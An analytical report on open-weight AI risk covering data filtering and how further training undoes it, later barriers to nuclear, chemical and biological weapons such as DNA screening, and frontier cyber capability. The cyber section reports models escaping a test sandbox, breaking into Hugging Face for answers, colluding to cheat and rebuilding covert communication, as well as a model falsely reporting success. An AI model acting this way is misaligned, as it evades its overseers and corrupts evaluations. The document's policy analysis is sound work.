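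Both amounts are tiny. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is roughly one novel, and 2.09 million is about twenty. Further training undid every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested. In their longest runs, the new method also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. These token counts are much lower than those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because they are based on how well a model predicts medical text in general. A model may recover the style and vocabulary of a subject well before it can answer specialised questions.

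Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences and help biologists understand and design proteins. Some developers in this field already rely on filtering. The makers of the open models Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, left out much of the available data on viruses. To find out how long this safeguard lasts, the team trained models of an existing design, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

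Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was uneven, and most of the decline on the mutation tests came from a single family of viruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Needing data for that training gives little protection in this case, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

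| Study | Largest model | Training data | What the filter removed | Further training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 550 billion tokens | Biology related to weapons | Resistant for up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Educational web pages | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights | About 21 billion tokens | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens after filtering, 2.09 million with the added method |
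| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | About 315 billion tokens | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the table, so whether these results apply to it depends on how they change with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a share of their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

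There is little public evidence from full-sized models. *Open Technical Problems* cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. Developers disclose so little about what they filter, and how thoroughly, that outsiders cannot easily explain why this result differs from those of the experiments.

### Material supplied at the time of use

Even a perfect filter controls only what the model has learned. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool that finds one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries, but when the prompt included the relevant summary, they did well, like the unfiltered model.

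Circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied passage even when it contained the answer, so it was a useful complement to filtering on a hosted model. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied material, and anyone who has downloaded a model can use both. *Open Technical Problems* lists this as an unsolved problem.

The result shows that filtering removes only part of the hazard. The weights hold both facts about a subject and a general ability to read, combine and apply whatever is in the prompt. A filter can keep out the facts but has to leave the general ability, because the model would not be useful for anything else without it. A filtered model can therefore still use a hazardous document placed in its prompt, but the attacker has to find that document first.

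That obstacle matters little if one public paper contains the answer, though O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with the same search tool could have found it without the model. Filtering hinders the attacker more if the useful knowledge is scattered across hundreds of papers or unpublished. A model without knowledge of a field may also search it poorly because it cannot identify the relevant results. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

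The open-book test was also designed to be easy enough that a non-expert could answer the questions at once after reading the summary. It therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer on a page, not that it can coach a novice through weeks of failed experiments. Troubleshooting draws on wide familiarity with what tends to go wrong, which a few pasted papers may not replace. Filtering might therefore limit a model's practical know-how more than its ability to supply information, but nobody has yet tested a filtered model as a laboratory coach.

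A provider can make use of the same weakness, but only if it hosts the model and keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could filter its model and then connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the hazardous knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give the provider's monitoring software more to detect.

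### Hacking and ordinary programming

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as particular facts in virology. It works poorly on general tendencies that require no specific knowledge, such as producing abusive text. Hacking fits neither description well. A filter can remove instructions for particular attacks, but finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding how programs work, which a model also needs in order to write or repair them.

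Reflection tried something close to this with Beam, an open-weight model of about 500 billion weights built largely for programming. It left operational hacking material out of the training data, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* still rates the finished model as competent at offensive tasks, within clear limits. Without an unfiltered version of Beam to compare, nobody can say how much the filter reduced its hacking ability. The filter also could not remove what Beam learned after pre-training, when it made more than 100 million practice attempts at tasks, many of them in software, and was rewarded for success.

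The same overlap affects other methods. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a technique that labels hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, so that the model can treat them differently. In biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities, but in computer security the researchers had to add more than 4,000 documents from the same field. Harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise refuse too much.

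Some researchers would not want to filter out hacking knowledge even if the filter worked. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that defenders need models with offensive skill. It suggests limiting the deepest attack capabilities to authorised users. It also notes that good records of real attacks are hard to obtain. If models have become skilled hackers despite that shortage, much of their skill probably comes from ordinary code, which developers could not filter out without making the models worse at programming.

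### The cost to legitimate science

Biology is easier to separate from a model's other uses, but performance in neighbouring subjects still drops. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered biology scores. Glarou and Jaggi found that every method they tried on medicine also reduced performance in biology, though much less than in medicine. *Deep Ignorance* used a deliberately broad word list, which also removed many harmless documents.

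A narrower filter would leave more science in the training data, but it might not work as well. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering an entire scientific domain seems to give durable protection, whereas filtering niche topics does not. Any rule that required filtering would have to specify how broad the filter should be.

The protein experiments suggest that a broad filter can sometimes do little harm to a model's other abilities. In models with 650 million weights, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data, with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5%. The broader filter had 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins and did almost no harm on other proteins. But many vaccine researchers want such a model specifically for its predictions about viral proteins, and an average over other proteins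 does not measure what they would lose.

The provider of a hosted model could offer the filtered version to the public and a complete one to vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford found that the developer could add the missing material back without training a second model from scratch. Other researchers are trying to confine sensitive capabilities to separate parts of a model, so that the developer can withhold those parts at release. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that this has worked only at small scale so far.

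An open-weight developer has to give everyone the same version. A vaccine laboratory that needed the filtered-out knowledge could restore it through further training, as an attacker could, and would probably find good data more easily. If that training is easy, the filter hinders legitimate scientists less but also offers less protection against attackers.

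## How strong are the later barriers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

Developers cannot yet reliably keep weapons knowledge out of open-weight models, so the risk depends heavily on what else an attacker must obtain after getting a model's answers. This differs so much between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that a single assessment of "weapons of mass destruction" would be misleading.

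### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, so a country has to concentrate that isotope in an enrichment plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Both routes take large, expensive installations and specialised parts, and nearly fifty governments restrict exports of those parts.

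The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, tracks plutonium and highly enriched uranium in almost every country without nuclear weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Some critics consider both figures too high because a skilled designer might need less.

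Nuclear safeguards work like a financial audit. Governments report what they hold and what they move. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare the results with those reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice within a month if a significant quantity of ready-to-use material goes missing, and within a year if the material would still need enriching.

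Most of the world's highly enriched uranium, more than a thousand tonnes, belongs to nuclear-armed states and is outside the IAEA's inspections. The agency also only counts material, and each state must guard its own. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. Governments can also shut inspectors out. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

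Even so, there is no public evidence that any terrorist group has come close to acquiring a significant quantity. The confirmed black-market seizures since the Soviet Union collapsed have involved a few kilograms at most.

Design knowledge has been a much weaker barrier since at least the 1960s. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily one more country could become a nuclear power. Three physicists took part, usually two at a time. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and experienced designers worked out what would have happened. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The government classified their work under secrecy rules that apply even to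 designs based on public sources.

Nobody built the device, so the physicists never had to obtain plutonium, shape it or manage a workforce. Such work caused much of the delay that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe in real programmes. The physicists also got better feedback from the experts' answers than a small country might have had. The experiment therefore doesn't show that making a bomb is easy, but it suggests that a model able to explain bomb physics would remove an obstacle that was already fairly low.

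Libya's attempt to build a nuclear weapon shows that obstacles remain even after a state has obtained a design. Libya had oil money and bought both centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. A good AI model might save a state's engineers some time, but a small group with the same model would still have no enriched uranium.

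None of this protects against a radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories hold radioactive sources under much lighter guard than fissile material. Gupta and colleagues at first found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Such a weapon would probably cause far more disruption than death.

### Chemical weapons

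Chemical weapons have no single scarce ingredient. Many of the starting materials, or precursors, have ordinary uses in pesticides, plastics or medicines, and industry ships some of them in bulk. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by sorting chemicals into three schedules according to how much legitimate use they have.

| Schedule | What it contains | Main control |
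|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some precursors, with almost no peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with modest industrial uses | Plants above a set size must declare what they make and accept inspections |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene | Higher thresholds and less frequent inspections |

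The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 500 staff in The Hague, carries out around 240 industrial inspections a year, although several thousand plants qualify for inspection. It has also verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Their destruction leaves far fewer finished weapons for a thief to steal.

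The Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker against governments that cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none ever has. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

Lists of named chemicals also go out of date. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists only after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. Chlorine is not listed because water companies depend on it, though the treaty bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

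The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed mainly to deal with states that could make weapons in factories. A terrorist group would need far smaller amounts of chemicals than plants have to declare, so the job of noticing such a group falls to police, customs officers and chemical companies. Some forty governments coordinate export controls on precursor chemicals through the informal Australia Group, but controls on sales within a country depend on national law. In the United States, the main federal programme requiring high-risk chemical sites to guard against theft and attack lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

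### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of the cases in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, pursued nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, very large assets, and graduates in chemistry, physics and biology. It bought a remote sheep station in Australia and looked for uranium there to build a nuclear weapon, but the effort failed. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax are not known to have killed anyone, and its anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines.

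The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly, and neighbours complained about leaks. The cult did make smaller amounts, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and fourteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting victims who died years later. Thousands more needed treatment. The batch used on the subway was impure and made in a hurry because the cult expected a police raid.

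This was a poor result given the cult's plans and budget, and people who doubt that chemical terrorism is easy often cite it. But the cult was able to buy the materials it needed through its own companies, before the convention was in force. Its problems were scaling up, quality and haste. A capable model might have helped with the first two, so the case is less reassuring about AI than it would be if the cult had been unable to buy the chemicals.

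It's hard to say how much chemistry help current models give. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the US government centre CAISI, which has since been renamed. Most older tests used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.

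The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model cannot distinguish good uses from bad. DualChem doesn't test purchasing or laboratory work, so its results are little evidence of whether someone with a correct answer could make anything.

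### Why pathogens have no equivalent of uranium

Pathogens are harder to audit than plutonium because they reproduce. A microscopic sample of a bacterium can grow into as much as its owner has the means to produce, so there is no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that inspectors treat as a significant quantity. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, and the equipment for handling them is much the same as in ordinary research and medicine. Smallpox is a partial exception, because only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held it since its eradication.

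International law is also weaker on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans them but has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from specialised companies, is the best available substitute for a material chokepoint. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes this case. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including screening. They and their research partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

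They give three reasons. Almost any attempt to engineer a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, whereas most other supplies matter only for some pathogens. An order for DNA also gives some indication of its purpose, unlike an order for pipettes. Long, accurate pieces of DNA are hard to make, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell them. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

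Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Building poliovirus from its published sequence cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and IFP estimates that the genetic material would now cost less than $1,000.

### How DNA screening works

A DNA supplier that screens orders makes two checks. It compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks the customer, for example whether they belong to a real institution, have published in the field or appear on a sanctions list. The supplier may still send a flagged sequence to a vaccine laboratory that has a good reason for ordering it, but should refuse a stranger who has no such reason, and may report that order to the authorities.

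The context argument is most persuasive here, because a supplier that knows the sequence, the customer and the delivery address can often tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

Suppliers can check sequences cheaply with free software, but checking customers costs more because somebody has to look into each one. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so the AI-assisted check would add little to the price, especially if suppliers accepted one another's results.

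The proposed goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both goals are met and an attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance of a refusal is about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. That would be a poor barrier if the attacker could keep trying, because three independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from suppliers reporting suspicious orders and from attackers being afraid to place them.

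IFP relies on both effects. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack in the cities that adopted it, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars had it. IFP also built a mathematical model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which screening gives little protection until 50–60% of suppliers screen, after which protection increases quickly.

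The comparison with car theft is imperfect because professional thieves steal many cars, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, whereas a terrorist may need to succeed only once. The mathematical model also requires estimates of how easily attackers are deterred, and nobody has good data on that.

How good current screening coverage looks depends on whether one counts orders or companies. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This doesn't show that the world has reached the 80% target, which refers to the share of companies that screen. That share matters because an attacker can choose a small company as easily as a large one. Some screening is also poor. Sentinel Bio had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to its shared office without being asked any questions, and several unpublished tests confirmed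 that a determined buyer could get past the industry's defences.

### Who has to screen

Until recently, screening was voluntary everywhere. The United States came closest to requiring it with a 2024 framework that told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers just had to attest that they screened. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the framework did not bind anyone outside federally funded research.

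A stricter policy replaced it on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the rules and test the screening software. A laboratory that breaks the policy can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

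It still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers will probably screen all customers because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that applies to every supplier. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

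The idea has unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker, asked legislators in June to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. It argued that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

Other governments are further behind:

| Place | Who has to screen now | What is under way |
|---|---|---|
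| United States | Suppliers of federally funded researchers, in stages until October 2027 | Bills to cover all suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | Nobody under an EU-wide rule | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening |
| New Zealand | Nobody yet | The government has introduced legislation |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but is not legally binding. In August 2026, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, said that ministers were considering whether to amend existing law to require screening. An analysis cited by IFP found that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for each £1 spent, by preventing pandemics.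 Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack.

In the EU, screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders varies among suppliers. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and a binding regulation.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US rules may lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep their US customers. At least one German supplier has already done so, after customers asked for DNA that would meet the conditions of US grants.

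### What screening misses

The hardest gap to close may be the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This rule applies only to new machines; the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*).

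Few such machines are in use, and they make shorter pieces than the mail-order companies do, so governments still have time to act before the machines spread. In November, Monrad and colleagues wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they could tell, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing them.

Short pieces of DNA are also harder to screen than whole genes. They reveal less about their purpose, up to five times as many companies make them, and those companies cannot see one another's orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the new US policy but thought its minimum length left a gap. Monrad and colleagues, who have more reason than most to defend screening, concede that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They are working on screening shorter sequences and on software that can handle AI-designed ones.

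Some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't require DNA synthesis. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that scientists have many other ways to alter DNA. IFP considers securing collections of live pathogens about as important as securing synthetic DNA, and it wants checks at contract laboratories, which do experiments for paying customers.

Funding is also uncertain, because the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds, and NIST has a lot to do in under a year. A later president could also weaken the policy, since it comes from the executive branch.

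### Detection, vaccines and clean air

After a nuclear explosion there is nothing left to stop, and doctors have only minutes or hours to treat people exposed to a nerve agent. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so further barriers can still limit the harm after the pathogen is released.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found four weeks sooner has infected only 1/128 as many people. Health authorities can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from hospitals and airports, instead of waiting for doctors to notice a cluster of strange cases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring. It also counts the ability to trace an attack to its source as a deterrent.

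Vaccines take many months to develop and distribute. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and many people in poor countries waited more than two years. AI may shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and public distrust will still cause delays.

The British government hopes a new organisation will speed up detection and vaccine development. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million for it. The state is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing the rest, mainly as computing, model credits and technical help, so the total overstates the cash available.

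Air hygiene could work from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light all reduce the amount of live virus that people in a room breathe in, whatever its origin. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, blocking two-thirds of transmissions is enough to stop an epidemic growing. Cleaner air and good masks could each provide part of that reduction. Cleaner air would do little against a disease that spreads through food or touch.

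In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but compliance is voluntary unless local rules adopt it. Fitting air-cleaning equipment in millions of schools, offices and buses would take many years. Clean air also reduces flu and colds, so the equipment would be useful even if no attack ever came. Cleaning indoor air resembles the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

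### Comparing the three

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce thing** | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Some precursors, none of them as scarce | No natural equivalent; synthetic DNA is the nearest substitute |
| **Who guards it** | States, with IAEA inspectors counting | National authorities, with treaty inspections of larger plants | DNA suppliers, with a partial legal duty in the US |
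| **Where the guard is thin** | Military stocks, hidden programmes, states that bar inspectors | Small quantities, unlisted chemicals, domestic sales | Private buyers, older benchtop machines, short pieces, live pathogens |
| **What remains after good advice** | Nearly everything | Purchasing, production, delivery | Laboratory skill, some purchasing checks, delivery |
| **Barriers after release** | Almost none | Protective equipment and rapid treatment | Detection, vaccines, clean air and isolation |

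The context view is strongest for nuclear weapons. Even if a model's weights contained all of bomb physics, its user would still need kilograms of fissile material, which governments count and guard. A hazard in the weights therefore adds little to the nuclear risk from small groups.

The later barriers are weakest for biological weapons. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan rightly recommend better DNA screening and tracking access to dangerous materials, but at the end of 2026 screening still has large gaps and no country requires all its suppliers to do it. A single failure could also do far more harm than in chemistry, because a contagious agent, unlike a chemical one, spreads from person to person.

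Judged only by past attacks, biology looks better protected than chemistry. Aum killed people with chemical weapons but failed in its attempts at biological ones, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. This protection seems to have come mainly from the difficulty of the work and from how few people wanted to attempt it. A model could change only the difficulty, and trials so far, using models from 2025, have not found a large effect on whether novices finish laboratory work.

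### What would change the ranking

The rating for biology could rise fairly quickly. The most convincing evidence would be undercover tests in which at least nine in ten suppliers, chosen from the whole market, stopped and reported dangerous orders. Locks on older machines and a law covering private buyers would also help. A monitoring system that reliably detected a simulated outbreak within days would strengthen the barriers that come afterwards.

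The later barriers could also weaken. If a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models showed that many more novices could complete the work, the skill barrier would matter less and the gaps in screening would matter more. Widespread sales of unrestricted benchtop machines that can make gene-length DNA would have a similar effect.

Chemical weapons would look more dangerous if investigators found small groups obtaining useful amounts of an agent without suppliers noticing, particularly if the groups had no trained chemist. The group in the best-known case so far had several trained chemists.

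Nuclear weapons would stop having the strongest later barriers of the three only if fissile material became easier to get. That could happen if a large stock went missing, or if a new enrichment method, such as one using lasers, let a small hidden workshop do what now takes a large plant. A model that helped invent such a method would be dangerous because it would make fissile material easier to get, which reciting bomb physics does not do.

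## Does anything material stand between cyber capability and harm?

A model's output can itself be a cyberattack, whereas in nuclear, chemical and biological work it is advice that somebody has to turn into a physical object. Most software contains mistakes, and an exploit is a program that uses one of them to do something the owner did not allow. Programs are text, so a language model can write an exploit. If the model has a connection to the target, it can run the exploit, see what happened and correct its own errors. The attacker needs little beyond computing time, so there is no supplier who could refuse an order.

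This makes hacking the hardest case to reconcile with the view that defences belong outside the model. The remaining barriers are the target's own defences, which may be strong, as at a bank with a security team, or weak, as at a clinic with a ten-year-old server.

### What the strongest models can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

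The bigger change was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried them most and was a main reason for its limited release.

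Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking skill, which Anthropic did not specifically train, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This helps explain why the skill is so hard to filter out. The model's users also needed little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. By contrast, Active Site's novices rarely finished their laboratory work, even with help from leading models.

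The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in three of ten attempts.

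A later version finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then beat that trend too. It is unclear by how much, because the model solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

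These simulations are easier than real attacks in some important ways. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but AISI does not know how the model would do against well-defended ones. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, describes the company's newer test, which uses real systems with their normal defences switched on.

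### What anyone can download

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the best hosted models. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. The American institute CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2 close in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

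Opus 4.6 could rarely build exploits, so matching it was less alarming than matching Mythos Preview would be. UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best hosted models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. However, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which only hosted models had done before.

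GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Zhipu had trained the model to find flaws, and its skill at exploiting them rose as a side effect.

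*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes Irregular's tests of the same model. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of them. In separate tests of finding software flaws, Irregular found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Scores on tests built from public code may therefore overstate how well a model would do on software that wasn't in its training data.

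AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the hazard before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from the training text and practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Such comparisons are rare for full-sized models. The filtering roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Filtering can apparently reduce hacking ability, but by less than it increases from one release to the next.

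### Attacks that models have carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, gives about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state and said a few of the intrusions had succeeded. It also said Claude sometimes falsely reported success, so the human operators had to check its work.

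The attackers had posed as a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude had access to the whole sequence of steps, but the steps didn't show whether the targets had agreed, which is what separates a test from an attack. Anthropic eventually worked out what was happening because the traffic ran through its own servers. If the group had used an open-weight model, only the 30 targets could have noticed the attack.

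The second case had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had worked together to cheat on impossible tasks some weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the flaws those models had used and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their means of communicating.

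The Hugging Face incident partly addresses the objection that AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, since Hugging Face is a working technology company with security staff. But one successful break-in does not show how often such attacks would succeed, and few criminals could match OpenAI's unreleased models or its supply of chips. Attackers have also begun to use freely available tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

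### What an attacker still has to get past

Several barriers remain, and they hinder different attackers.

| Barrier | Whom it hinders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patched software | Everyone | Unknown flaws, and fixes that owners have not installed |
| Access controls, such as a second login step | Everyone | Mistakes in how people set them up |
| Monitoring | Everyone, especially attackers who make many attempts | Many small organisations have nobody watching |
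| Computing costs | Attackers with small budgets | Low prices |
| Cashing out | Thieves | Spies and saboteurs do not need the money |
| Knowledge of machinery | Saboteurs who want physical damage | An attacker can hurt people without touching machinery |

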